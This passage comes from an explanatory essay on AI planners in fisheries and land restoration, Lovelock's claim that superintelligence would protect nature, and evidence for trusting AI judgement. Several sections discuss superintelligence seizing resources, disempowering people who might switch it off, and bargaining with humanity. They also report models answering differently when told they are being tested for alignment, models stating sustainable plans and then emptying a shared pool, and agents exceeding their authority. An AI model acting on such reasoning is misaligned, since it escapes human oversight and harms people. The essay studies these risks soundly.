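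*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) reported similar results from an earlier experiment. It put 16 players in a network where each could pay to help their neighbours. A trained planner recommended which links to make or break, and the players could refuse. By the last round, 77.7% of players were cooperating, compared with 61.2% under a hand-written rule that grouped cooperators together and 42.8% when the network never changed. This planner was also fairly lenient with selfish players and tended to place them in small groups of cooperators. Both experiments came from Google DeepMind and share several authors, so a replication by an independent team would add a good deal to the evidence.

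### Setting a fishing quota

Untrained people manage simulated fisheries badly. In *Human judgment vs. theoretical models for the management of ecological resources*, Holden and Ellner (2016) had students manage a herring stock and a salmon stock in a computer game. They then ran simple mathematical models on the same games, with the same good and bad years. The models estimated how fast the stock grew, calculated how many fish to leave in the water, and allotted the rest to the catch. In the herring game, the best plan was to leave 2,049 tons each year in a sea that could hold 5,400.

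On average, the students did much worse than the models. Even models that ignored the ages of the salmon, and so managed them poorly, beat the students 66% of the time. The students had practised for only eight turns, and an experienced manager might have done much better. The game also ran on equations for which mathematicians already knew the best strategy, which favoured the models. The models used ordinary curve-fitting, not advanced AI. If models this simple beat unaided judgement, an AI planner has to outperform them to be worth using.

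Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025), in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, made that comparison for walleye, a fish that anglers catch in the lakes of Alberta, Canada. In their simulation, about one year in 40 produces 10 to 30 times the usual number of young fish. Each year a survey estimates the stock, with some error, and a rule decides what share of it anglers may take. The researchers tested five rules:

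- **Fixed share:** the same share every year.
- **Standard rule:** a rule that the Canadian government recommends. It bans fishing when the stock is below 40% of a reference level and gradually raises the permitted share until the stock reaches 80%.
- **Tuned rule:** the same kind of rule, with its three settings adjusted by computer.
- **Planner:** a neural network that learned by reinforcement learning and saw only the size of the stock.
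- **Planner with weights:** a similar network that also saw the average weight of the fish.

The researchers tuned or trained the rules separately for three goals: the largest total catch, a good catch that varied little from year to year, and the largest catch of trophy fish more than ten years old. The table shows average scores, scaled so that the standard rule scores 100.

| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
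|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed share | 104 | 110 | 106 |
| Tuned rule | 111 | 110 | 97 |
| Planner | 109 | 110 | 102 |
| Planner with weights | 109 | 107 | 139 |

When the goal was total catch or a steady catch, the neural networks did no better than a well-tuned simple rule. They had a clear advantage only when the goal was trophy fishing and the network was given the fish's average weight. That network stopped fishing after a boom in young fish until those fish were about 8 to 15 years old, then allowed a short burst of very heavy fishing.

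This advantage may come more from measuring the fish's average weight than from the neural network. None of the simple rules could use that measurement, and without it the network scored about the same as they did. Koster and colleagues turned their planner's strategy into a simple rule, and someone could try the same here, for example by keeping a lake closed until its fish reach a certain average weight. The goal counted only trophy fish, so the planner lost nothing by closing a lake for years, which anglers might dislike.

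### Choosing land to restore

Restoring land involves more choices than setting one quota. A government with money to restore 30% of a damaged region may have thousands of places to choose from, and each place affects its neighbours because seeds spread. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026) used their software, CAPTAIN, to train AI planners for this task.

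The planners practised on a simulated region with 128 × 128 squares, each 25 km wide. The coastline and climate came from part of Central and South America, but the researchers invented the species, the damage and the costs. In each square, the number of plants of a species changes at every step by this formula:

*new number = N × (1 − S × D) × G + I*

*N* is the current number of plants, *S* is how sensitive the species is to disturbance, *D* is how disturbed the square is, *G* is the species' growth and *I* is the number of new plants from seeds that arrive from other squares. The total can't exceed what the square can support. Suppose a square has 10 plants, with *S* = 0.5, *D* = 0.8, *G* = 1.5 and *I* = 1. The number stays at 10 while the disturbance lasts. If the planner restores the square, *D* falls to zero and the number rises to 16 at the next step.

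A planner restores 100 squares at each of 30 steps, and its reward is a weighted sum:

*reward = (carbon weight × carbon score) + (species weight × species score) + (cost weight × cost score)*

The carbon score measures how much of the region's lost carbon has returned. The species score depends on how much of each species' population lives on restored land, and the cost score is higher for a cheaper programme. The researchers trained five planners, all with a cost weight of 0.5. Across the five, the carbon weight fell from 0.5 to 0 and the species weight rose from 0 to 0.5.

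Two hypothetical places with the same cost illustrate the effect of the weights. A wet valley scores 0.8 for carbon and 0.2 for species, while a rocky hillside scores 0.3 for carbon and 0.9 for species.

| Carbon weight | Species weight | Valley | Hillside | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Valley |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.21 | Valley |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Hillside |
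| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.39 | Hillside |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.45 | Hillside |

CAPTAIN scores whole programmes rather than single places, but the weights work in the same way. The facts about the valley and the hillside are the same in every row, and the ranking changes only because someone decided how much a rare plant matters compared with a tonne of carbon. The species score also depends on such a decision, since protecting part of a critically endangered species' population counts 64 times as much as protecting the same share of a common one. An ecologist could defend that factor, but could probably also defend a factor of 20.

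Across 100 simulations, the carbon-only planner increased the region's carbon by 24%, and the species-only planner by just over 11%. The carbon-only planner lowered the extinction risk of 30% of species, while every planner with some weight on species did so for more than 70%. A species weight of 0.1 gave most of the benefit. Simple selection rules, such as choosing the places with the most threatened species for the money, did substantially worse than the trained planners. So learning seems to have been more useful here than in the walleye simulation, probably because the planner had to consider how thousands of places affect one another.

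The researchers also applied the method to the Atlantic Forest of South America, using maps of where more than 3,700 species of trees and shrubs could live. The planners chose about 4,800 squares, this time 10 km wide.

| Goal | Carbon gained (tonnes per hectare) | Species left with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon only | 69–70 | 42–55 |
| Carbon and species equally | 54–59 | 3–16 |
| Species only | 30–37 | 2–8 |

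Only 34.5% of the places in the carbon-only plan were also in the species-only plan. A plan that weighted carbon and species equally gave up about 18% of the carbon but left far fewer species unprotected. Most people would probably accept that trade-off, but a government that had already promised the carbon to buyers might not.

The species results are partly built into the method. In the model, a species moves to a lower risk category once restored land covers enough of its natural range, and the planners were also rewarded for having species on restored land. The researchers therefore graded the planners largely on what they had trained them to do. Only a field study could show whether the species would survive. The researchers drew the species' growth rates and sensitivity to disturbance at random, because nobody has measured them for most of these trees. When they added errors to the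 carbon and cost figures, repeated runs sometimes agreed on as few as 51% of the places. They call the study a proof of concept. Four of its eight authors co-founded the company behind CAPTAIN.

### When the measure replaces the goal

A planner needs a measurable goal, but what people want is often hard to measure. Designers then use a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually rises and falls with the real goal. Stored carbon is a common proxy for the health of a forest, because old natural forests tend to store a lot of it and contain many species.

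Carbon credits pay for each tonne that a project captures, regardless of location. Silvestro and colleagues point out that this encourages developers to choose cheap land and the fastest-growing trees. They cite research by Parr and colleagues on Africa, where developers have planted fast-growing foreign trees, harming native plants and animals. These plantations still count as successful under the contract because they capture plenty of carbon.

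Suppose a hectare of native woodland stores 100 tonnes of carbon and supports 60 native species, while a plantation of foreign trees stores 140 tonnes and supports five. Carbon is a fairly good guide to wildlife when a planner is choosing only between patches of native woodland. If someone adds plantations to the list, a planner that maximizes carbon will choose them every time. A more capable planner could do even more harm, because it would search more options and be more likely to find ones that do well on the proxy (carbon) but badly on the real goal (wildlife).

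Developers may know all this and still choose the plantation. In CAPTAIN's simulations, the researchers set the price of carbon credits so that the carbon-only plan broke even. At that price, the plan with a species weight of 0.1 made a loss equal to 10% of its cost, and the species-only plan lost about half of its cost.

Adding species to the reward solves this problem, but only for the species on the list. The Atlantic Forest data covered trees and shrubs, so a frog or a grassland bird would be protected only if it lived where rare trees did. The farmers on the chosen land appeared only as a cost. The planner gives no weight to needs that aren't included, and Silvestro and colleagues say that a real plan should include the needs and knowledge of local and Indigenous communities, for example by leaving out land that isn't available.

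### Results from real resources

Koster's study had real people use an imaginary pool, and the walleye, herring and restored forests were all computer simulations. There is less evidence from resources that people actually use, and much of it concerns forecasts or simple rules rather than AI planners.

*Leveraging statistical models to improve pre-season forecasting and in-season management* (2025) applies statistical models to a real recreational fishery for gag, a kind of grouper. Compared with managers' current methods, the models cut forecasting errors by an average of more than 32% before the season and almost 20% during it. They account for how anglers change their behaviour when managers shorten the season, and they estimate the chance of exceeding the quota for any season length, but managers still choose the length. The better forecasts are of practical use, but the paper shows only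 how well the models match recorded catches. It doesn't show how the fish fare when managers rely on them.

Simple rules have a longer record in managing fisheries. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* (2013) compared groundfish stocks off western North America, some managed under rules that cut fishing when a stock falls too low. Stocks under such rules stayed closer to their targets and were less likely to miss them in the harmful direction. Most of those stocks were in American waters, where the law stops fishing for a stock that falls below its limit. In British Columbia, officials and the minister had more discretion. So the rules may have worked partly because politicians couldn't ignore them, an advantage that better calculation alone would not provide.

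AI has controlled some real equipment successfully. Google reported in 2016 that a DeepMind system had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. Two years later it let a newer version control the cooling directly, with operators able to take over, and reported savings of about 30%. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by a DeepMind team, reports savings of 9% and 13% at two other sites. All these figures come from the developers.

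A greenhouse competition in the Netherlands provides a rare comparison between AI and skilled people. In 2018, Wageningen University had five teams use AI to grow cucumbers remotely for four months, while experienced growers ran another greenhouse compartment by hand. One team made a larger profit than the growers, which is encouraging, but the other four did not, and the competition covered only one crop in one season.

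A cooling system or a greenhouse is much easier to manage than a fishery. Sensors in them measure almost everything that matters, mistakes show up within hours or days, and an operator can usually reverse them. The 120-tonne-a-year fishery described at the start looked healthy for a decade while its stock was shrinking. None of the studies here put an AI planner in charge of a wild fish stock or a forest, so they don't show whether an AI planner would still do well with bad data, slow feedback and people who break the rules.

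### Who chooses the weights?

The five CAPTAIN planners had the same kind of network, the same information about each place and the same training method. They differed only in the weights the researchers put in the reward, so the carbon-only planner was no more callous than the species-only one. Experiments of this kind can measure how well a system pursues a goal, but not which goal an AI would pursue if it had aims of its own, because the designers chose the goal before training. Even a perfect record of restoring forests would show only that the system could do what it was rewarded for.

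Choosing the goal needs as much care as training the planner. ICCAT, the international commission that manages Atlantic tuna, treats these as separate tasks. According to ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE*, its scientists began consulting a panel of member governments in 2019 about the objectives for bluefin tuna, and then tested procedures for setting catches. ICCAT has had a procedure for bluefin since 2022. Scientists have also tried a neural network in these tests. It matched catches to the available fish better than conventional procedures did, but only in simulation.

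An AI planner could make such choices more open, because someone has to write the weights down before it can start. In 1989, Canada's fisheries minister never had to say how many tonnes of cod a job in a fish plant was worth. To use a planner, he would have had to give a number, which the inshore fishermen could have disputed. But a choice can also go unnoticed when it is made by changing a number. If a ministry quietly lowered the weight for critically endangered species from 64 to 16, few voters would notice, and the planner would still produce a map that looked just as polished.

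## Would a superintelligent AI protect the living world for its own reasons?

The AI planners in the restoration study protected rare trees because researchers had rewarded them for it. A superintelligence might have aims that nobody chose. In *Novacene* (2019), James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, argued that it would look after living things anyway, because its own survival would depend on them.

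### Lovelock's argument

Lovelock expected electronic minds to design their own successors and to become thousands of times more intelligent than people. He called them cyborgs, although he imagined them without any flesh. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The sun is slowly getting hotter, and will make the Earth uninhabitable unless something keeps the planet cool.
2. Electronic minds could no more survive on an overheated Earth than we could.
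3. Living things keep the planet cool, mainly by taking carbon dioxide out of the air.
4. So electronic minds will preserve living things, including people, in their own interest.
5. So people and machines will not go to war.

Lovelock (2020) concluded in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an article adapted from the book, that "Gaia will keep the peace." If he was right, nobody would have to work out how to give AI good aims, because a purely selfish machine would behave well enough.

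The third premise comes from the Gaia hypothesis, which Lovelock developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis in the 1970s. The hypothesis holds that living things and their surroundings form a single self-regulating system that keeps the planet fit for life. The London Review of Books' *Our Cyborg Progeny* distinguishes a weak version, in which life strongly influences the air and the temperature, from a strong one, in which life changes its environment to sustain itself. Scientists widely accept the weak version. The chalk cliffs of southern England, for example, consist of the shells of tiny sea creatures, and the carbon in those shells would otherwise have added to the carbon dioxide in the air.

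Critics of the strong version objected that plants and microbes can't plan a climate. In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson answered with Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet that has only black daisies and white daisies and orbits a slowly brightening star. While the planet is cool, black daisies do best because they absorb sunlight, and they warm the planet as they spread. As the star brightens, white daisies gain the advantage because they reflect sunlight, and they cool the planet. Its temperature stays nearly steady through a large rise in the star's brightness, without any planning by the daisies.

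Daisyworld shows that life could regulate a planet's climate without foresight, but not that life on Earth does so. Real organisms can also upset the climate, as the first oxygen-producing bacteria may have done. Watson later suggested that complex life could have evolved only on a planet whose climate happened to stay stable. If so, any observer would find a stable past, so Earth's past stability gives little assurance about its future. Lovelock's argument about machines can still hold, because it requires only that living things are cooling the planet now.

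### Do machines need a cool Earth?

Lovelock put the upper temperature limit for any kind of life on Earth at about 50°C in one passage and 47°C in another. In an extract from *Novacene* in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019), he accepted that electronic life could in theory stand perhaps 200°C, but he set the limit lower because of the oceans. Warm seas put more water vapour into the air, the vapour traps heat, and the extra heat evaporates more water. Past a certain point, he thought, this would cause runaway warming and leave the Earth like Venus.

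That gives a machine a reason to stop the planet's average temperature, now 15°C, from reaching 47°C. But a rise of 10 or 15 degrees would be catastrophic for people and many other species without yet endangering the machines. Lovelock, in *Gaia's Fever*, worried that a warmer Earth would be less able to recover from an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption. A cautious machine might share that worry, but it could also protect itself by keeping copies of its mind elsewhere.

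Lovelock's argument also sets no lower limit on temperature. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which they shed more easily in cold surroundings. An Earth at −20°C might suit them very well but would kill most life on land. Lovelock himself thought that oxygen would be a nuisance to machines and that the planet would be far too wet for them.

Today's hardware is not very delicate either. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced in January 2026 that water at 45°C could cool its newest systems. NASA engineers have run simple silicon carbide circuits for a year at 500°C, hotter than the surface of Venus. Nobody has built a powerful computer that works at such temperatures, but a superintelligence could presumably improve on our designs.

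### Could machines do the cooling themselves?

Lovelock expected electronic minds to be capable of vast engineering projects. He suggested that they might cover large areas of the Earth with mirrors (Powell, 2019, *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*). A mirror would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, as white daisies do in Daisyworld, so the model gives no reason why the cooling has to come from something alive.

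The sun brightens by roughly 1% every 100 million years. To cancel that increase, a shade in space would have to block 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Its shadow would need to cover about 1.3 million of the 128 million square kilometres of the Earth's disc, roughly the area of Peru. This would be an enormous project for people, but the machines in Lovelock's account would have a very long time to do it. They could also remove carbon dioxide chemically, for instance by spreading crushed rock that reacts with it.

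Forests and plankton would still have an advantage at first, because they already exist and repair themselves. A sensible machine would be slow to destroy them before it had tested another way to cool the planet. But it would have no reason to keep the species that contribute little to cooling, including most frogs and probably all tigers. Plankton and fast-growing trees alone might cool the planet just as well, much as a tree plantation can satisfy a carbon contract.

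The argument is weakest where it concerns people. In BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, an interviewer asked why the machines would need us. Lovelock replied that plants have to capture sunlight, while the human contribution is "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". But he expected machines to be far more intelligent than people. People are also warming the planet by burning fossil fuels, so a machine that cared only about keeping the Earth cool might want to protect the forests from us.

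### How long would the dependence last?

Lovelock wrote that the machines would need us and the rest of the living world "initially at least". Later, he suggested, they might ask themselves why they should stay on Earth. If they stayed, they might replace green plants with devices that turn sunlight into electricity. Oxygen would fall, and the sky would turn from blue to brown. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," he wrote, adding that he didn't expect the machines to grieve for people.

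Accounts of Lovelock's timetable differ. In Powell's report, the age of electronic life lasts about a billion years. In *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, Appleyard gives it about a century, after which the future is unknowable but need not be catastrophic for people. Appleyard's account deserves some weight because he edited Lovelock's book. He adds that the machines will probably have solved the problem of warming by then. If so, they would no longer have their main reason for keeping the peace.

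The natural deadline is much further away. Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future* reports that the sun will overwhelm life's ability to keep the planet cool in about a billion years. Some plants might last nearly as long as the oceans. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) describes a study that sets the limit for land plants at 65°C, because one grass can survive that temperature beside hot springs with the help of a fungus. Life could therefore keep cooling the planet for a very long time, but a machine would stop depending on it as soon as it had an easier or more reliable way to do the same.

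David Grinspoon, an astrobiologist who takes the Gaia hypothesis seriously, told Powell that nobody knows how the arrival of such minds would unfold, because nobody knows how brains work or what consciousness is. Even if Lovelock's assumptions are correct, his argument supports only temporary protection of the living world.

### Machines also compete for energy

Lovelock focused on a cool planet, which machines and living things would both need. They would also both need energy and land, and what one side uses may not be available to the other. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. If their use kept growing at that rate, data centres would need as much electricity by the mid-2050s as the whole world used in 2024.

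Such growth may well slow, and AI accounts for only part of the demand. But in Ireland, data centres already used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's statistics office. Here the owners of data centres are competing with other people for electricity, but the example shows that useful machines can use a large share of a resource without anyone intending to deprive others.

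Machines could overheat the planet by themselves. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy. If machines used 1,200 terawatts of nuclear power on Earth, about six doublings of today's energy use, they would add as much heat as a 1% brighter sun. The sun takes about 100 million years to brighten that much. A machine with Lovelock's priorities would stop well before that point or move its factories into space. Rival machines might not, because each would gain from using more energy while all of them shared the harm, as happens when rival skippers overfish.

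### When a selfish owner profits from extinction

Suppose one highly skilled owner has sole control of the fishery described at the start, with its capacity of 1,000 tonnes and growth rate of 0.4. The owner has every reason to understand the stock, and nobody else can take the fish. In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973), the mathematician Colin Clark showed that such an owner might still make the most profit by killing all the fish.

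The simplest version of the result assumes that fish have a constant price and cost nothing to catch. It also assumes that the owner values them only as catch, can take them as fast as it likes, and discounts the future at a rate *d* per year. At *d* = 0.1, a tonne caught next year is worth about nine-tenths of a tonne caught today to the owner.

One more tonne of fish in the water raises the yearly growth by 0.4 × (1 − *N*/500) tonnes, where *N* is the present stock. The owner can treat this as the interest on leaving the tonne uncaught. If the interest is below *d*, it earns more by catching the fish now. It therefore fishes the stock down until the two are equal:

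*N = 500 × (1 − d/0.4)*

| Discount rate | Stock the owner keeps (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 375 | 94 |
| 0.2 | 250 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 125 | 44 |
| 0.4 or more | 0 | 0 |

An owner with a stock of 500 tonnes of fish could catch it all at once or take 100 tonnes a year forever. At a discount rate of 0.1, the endless supply is worth 1,000 tonnes today, twice the whole stock. At a rate of 0.4, it is worth only 250 tonnes, so an owner who reasons correctly would catch all the fish at once.

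Even a machine that expected to live for a million years might sell the fish, because *d* also reflects what the owner could earn elsewhere. If machines could double the number of their factories every year, they would get a better return by selling the fish and building factories, however patient they were. Trees and whales grow far more slowly than these fish, so they would be in danger at much lower values of *d*. Discounting also weakens Lovelock's argument about a cool climate, because an owner that discounts at just 1% a year values a benefit a thousand years away at less than a twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today.

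Other economists found that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Fish usually become more expensive to catch as they become scarcer, and Sinn (1982) found that in a model that includes this, even a slow-growing species should not go extinct. That protection would weaken if better technology made the last fish cheap to find. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, assumed that the benefit of a catch is not proportional to its size. In their model, extinction is optimal only if the stock is already small, even when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential.

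Even a patient owner may also drive a species to extinction. Some animals can't recover once their numbers fall below a minimum. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) showed that when the stock of such a species is small enough, a profit-seeking owner does best to harvest all of it, whatever the discount rate. None of these owners lacks knowledge or skill, but they would all behave differently if they valued living fish for their own sake.

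### Does almost any goal call for more resources?

Some AI researchers think Lovelock had the effect of self-interest backwards. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that very different AI systems would tend to want some of the same things, including their own survival and more resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument has four steps:

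1. Nearly every goal takes matter and energy, and an agent with more of them can usually achieve its goal more fully or more surely.
2. A superintelligence would recognise this, whatever its goal was.
3. Living things occupy land, absorb sunlight and consist of useful atoms.
4. So unless its goal gave living things some weight, a superintelligence would have a reason to take what they use.

A superintelligent AI could destroy living things without malice. A system whose goal was to prove as many theorems as possible might build computers over a rainforest with no feeling about the rainforest. People have destroyed many species in much the same way, while growing food or looking for timber.

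The first step is true of goals with no upper limit, such as proving ever more theorems, but less clearly true of modest ones. An AI that wanted to keep one garden in perfect order might have no use for a second planet. Bostrom answers that even a modest goal can leave an agent wanting more certainty, so the AI might build defences against every imaginable threat to the garden. But if covering a continent with defences raised its chance of success from 99.99% to 99.991%, a very slight preference for leaving the continent alone would be enough to stop it.

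An AI's goals may cover how it acts as well as what it brings about. Most people who want money don't rob their neighbours, even when they would get away with it. Developers could try to train similar limits into AI, and Omohundro himself presented these drives as tendencies that designers could counteract. But it is difficult to make such limits hold in a system clever enough to find loopholes.

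The fourth step also assumes that an AI with a reason to take resources would take them. But it could lose more than it gained, especially if the owners fought back. So the argument shows that a superintelligence's indifference would be dangerous, but not that it would strip the planet. It also shows that protection would have to come from the AI's aims or from something that made taking resources not worthwhile.

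### Would AI want to preserve nature?

People protect species that are of little practical use to them. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* (If Anyone Builds It), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, reject the hope that AI would do the same. Their main reason is that they expect training to give AI strange and complicated desires that don't particularly resemble ours. They regard the human wish to preserve nature as one of many odd drives people happen to have.

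They add that even a humanlike wish to preserve nature might not help us much. People campaign for pandas while less appealing animals, such as the giant earwig, die out almost unnoticed. Many would gladly get rid of malaria-carrying mosquitoes. If we had the technology, we might alter botflies, whose young grow inside living animals, so that they caused less pain. An AI might likewise preserve people in an edited form, perhaps without loneliness or without music.

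Their second reason is persuasive about what preservation would involve. An AI that cared deeply about the suffering of wild animals might want to end predation, while one that cared about species might not mind how much each animal suffered. Both would in some sense be protecting the living world, but the forests they produced would be very different.

The first reason is harder to assess. Language models learn from human writing, which often expresses affection for nature, so their values may be less alien than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But a single sentence in the prompt made the models in the fishing experiments generous or selfish. If a model's fondness for nature is as easy to change, it might not survive the training that turns a language model into a superintelligence.

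### How little would it cost to spare the Earth?

A superintelligence might protect living things even if it cared about them only slightly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that even a very slight concern for people could be enough for an AI to spare them, because doing so would take so few of its resources. The same reasoning applies to forests and oceans. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. An AI that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving that part alone, and our galaxy has billions of other stars.

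Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that being able to spare the Earth with little sacrifice doesn't give an AI a reason to do it. He compared the Earth's share of the sunlight to $77 out of $170 billion, which was about Bernard Arnault's fortune, and noted that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. That is true, but Arnault would probably pay $77 to prevent a stranger's death if someone gave him the choice. The analogy doesn't settle whether an AI would have the small amount of concern that Christiano has in mind. If it had none, the Earth would be in danger whenever destroying it was even slightly convenient.

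Sparing the Earth would also require a much greater sacrifice at the start. A new superintelligence would have its computers and factories on Earth, and for some time it would have nothing else. Leaving the planet alone might mean giving up most of what it could reach, or waiting while people tried to switch it off. It might spare the Earth only if it could put up with a slower start.

A superintelligent AI might treat people and the rest of nature differently. If it wanted security, it might remove people, or their ability to resist, but leave forests standing, because a forest can't build a rival AI or cut a power cable. If it cared a little about people but not about wildlife, it might keep a few cities comfortable and use everything else.

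### Would cooperation be cheaper than conflict?

Even an AI that cared only about its own goals might do better by working with people than by fighting them. Dangerous neighbours often coexist peacefully in nature. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys and rarely touch their young, and the wolves benefit from this restraint. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported in 2015 that the wolves caught a rodent in 67% of attempts among the monkeys, compared with 25% elsewhere.

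People and AI would have a great advantage over wolves and monkeys because they could talk to each other. The researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that ants could do useful jobs for us, such as cleaning narrow pipes, and that we don't trade with them mainly because we can't explain what we want. An AI could explain what it wanted to us. A more intelligent AI might also find ways to work together, or to stay out of each other's way, that nobody has thought of.

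Wars between people give a similar reason for hope. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that, because both sides lose something by fighting, there is normally a deal they would both prefer to war. Suppose people and an AI are disputing resources worth 100 units, the AI has an 80% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. On average, the AI could expect 70 units from a war and people could expect 10, so both would do better with any deal that gave the AI between 70 and 90 units and people the rest.

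If the AI's chance of winning rose to 99% and its losses from fighting fell to one unit, it could expect 98 units from a war. People could hope to keep at most two. Cooperation would still waste less than conflict, but the terms would be terrible for people. Fearon also explained that such deals can fail when one side is growing stronger, as an AI that improved every month would be. That side can't easily promise not to demand more later, so its weaker opponent may decide to fight while it still has a chance.

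An AI might also ignore us, as we ignore most of the life in the sea. This would be harmless if it only did mathematics in a few buildings, but disastrous if it needed the land. We can't tell which is more likely from how often animals live side by side, or from the fate of the gorillas.

Cooperation looks most secure while an AI depends on people to run power stations, make chips and repair its machines. That work protects us only until machines can do it more cheaply, and the same is true of the cooling that Lovelock thought would keep the peace. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920, when farms and cities still relied on them, but only about three million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over the work.

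## What evidence could show that AI judgement is good enough?

Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test it, but ministries and armies still have to decide how far to trust the systems they can buy today. They could ask for evidence ranging from a model's answers about its own values to a record of its real decisions over several years.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
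|---|---|---|
| Stated opinions | What a model answers when someone asks | Whether it would act that way |
| Simulations | How it acts under rules that researchers chose | Whether a real decision would work like the simulation |
| Matched trials | Whether it beats particular people at the same task with the same information | How it would do when the stakes are real |
| Advice recorded but not acted on | What it would have recommended in real cases | What would have happened if someone had followed the advice |
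| Limited real authority | What happens when its decisions take effect | How it would handle bigger or rarer decisions |
| Incident records | That a certain kind of failure can happen | How often it happens |

The first five kinds of evidence run from weakest to strongest. Stated opinions are the weakest because a model may not act on them. In Borah's resource game, several models chose the sustainable plan when asked about it and then emptied the pool when they played. Most of the evidence about AI and war comes from simulations. Matched trials are rarer and hard to get right. Even in the apple-harvesting game, people saw a picture while the models read a description.

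Recorded advice has the advantage of coming from real cases. Suppose a ministry sets a fishing quota of 110 tonnes after an AI system recommended 90. Five years later, reviewers can check whether the system predicted the fish stock correctly, but they can't see how the fishery would have done with a quota of 90 tonnes.

Driverless cars are the clearest example of AI with real but limited authority, because a company chooses the cities where they drive and can recall them. Waymo's cars had covered 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites comparisons with human drivers over part of that distance. Over 7.1 million miles, the cars had 80% fewer reported-injury crashes per mile, and over 56.7 million miles, the biggest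 improvement was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's own researchers made those comparisons, but they used data from real driving.

Incident records can show that AI agents are dangerous, but not that they are safe. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had acted beyond the authority people had given them. These disclosures disprove any claim that such agents never do this. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tasks the agents did properly and how many incidents nobody noticed.

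### One sentence that made models less willing to start a war

Anyone who relies on a test assumes that the model would behave much the same way in use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) checked this assumption with 20 models from 13 developers. Each model played the leader of a country deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to make another government change a policy. The prompt gave five forecasts, each either "low" or "high": the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. For each of the 32 possible combinations, every model rated its willingness to order the war from 0 to 100, ten times with the plain prompt and ten times with one extra sentence at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

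The extra sentence cut the average willingness rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the rating fell for all 20 models. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell least, by about five points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell most, from 26.8 to almost zero.

The extra sentence also changed which facts mattered most. With the plain prompt, the probability of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, and civilian victims on those of the other three. With the extra sentence, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models and success for eight. Because the sentence also narrowed the range of the ratings, Chupilkin rescaled them to compare the effects fairly. The table shows how much the rating moved when each fact changed from low to high, in standard deviations (a measure of how much a model's ratings vary).

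| Fact | Plain prompt | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Overall, the weight the models gave to civilian victims rose by too little to distinguish from chance. They gave less weight to winning and popularity, and also to soldiers' deaths and money.

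This weakens the evidence from tests. If an inspector tells a model what a test is for, the model may decide differently than it would for a defence ministry. It could pass with a low average score and still put success first when the sentence explaining the test is removed. But the higher score without that sentence doesn't necessarily show how the models would really decide. They may have guessed that the plain prompt was a test too, and real leaders don't decide on a war from five words in a list.

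The result doesn't prove that any model was deceiving anyone. Deception would mean that a model hid its real aim, and the experiment recorded only prompts and ratings. A cooperative model could have read the sentence as a request to apply human values, much as people do when a researcher tells them that a questionnaire is about prejudice. Two further experiments would help to separate the explanations. One would ask models to answer in line with human values without mentioning a test. If the ratings fell just as far, the word "tested" would not explain the fall. The other would tell the models that the test was of strategic skill. If their support for war then rose, they would be following whatever purpose the prompt described.

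Chupilkin notes several limits of the study. It tested only one sentence, which was unusually blunt. The labels "low" and "high" don't show how models respond to actual numbers of deaths, and companies can change their models without notice. The 20 models were also not a random sample, although such a uniform result is unlikely to be due to chance. A government could keep the sentence in its prompts permanently, but another government could just as easily write one with the opposite effect.

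### How many clean trials does it take to rule out a rare disaster?

Suppose an AI system gives disastrous advice with probability *p* each time someone consults it. The chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

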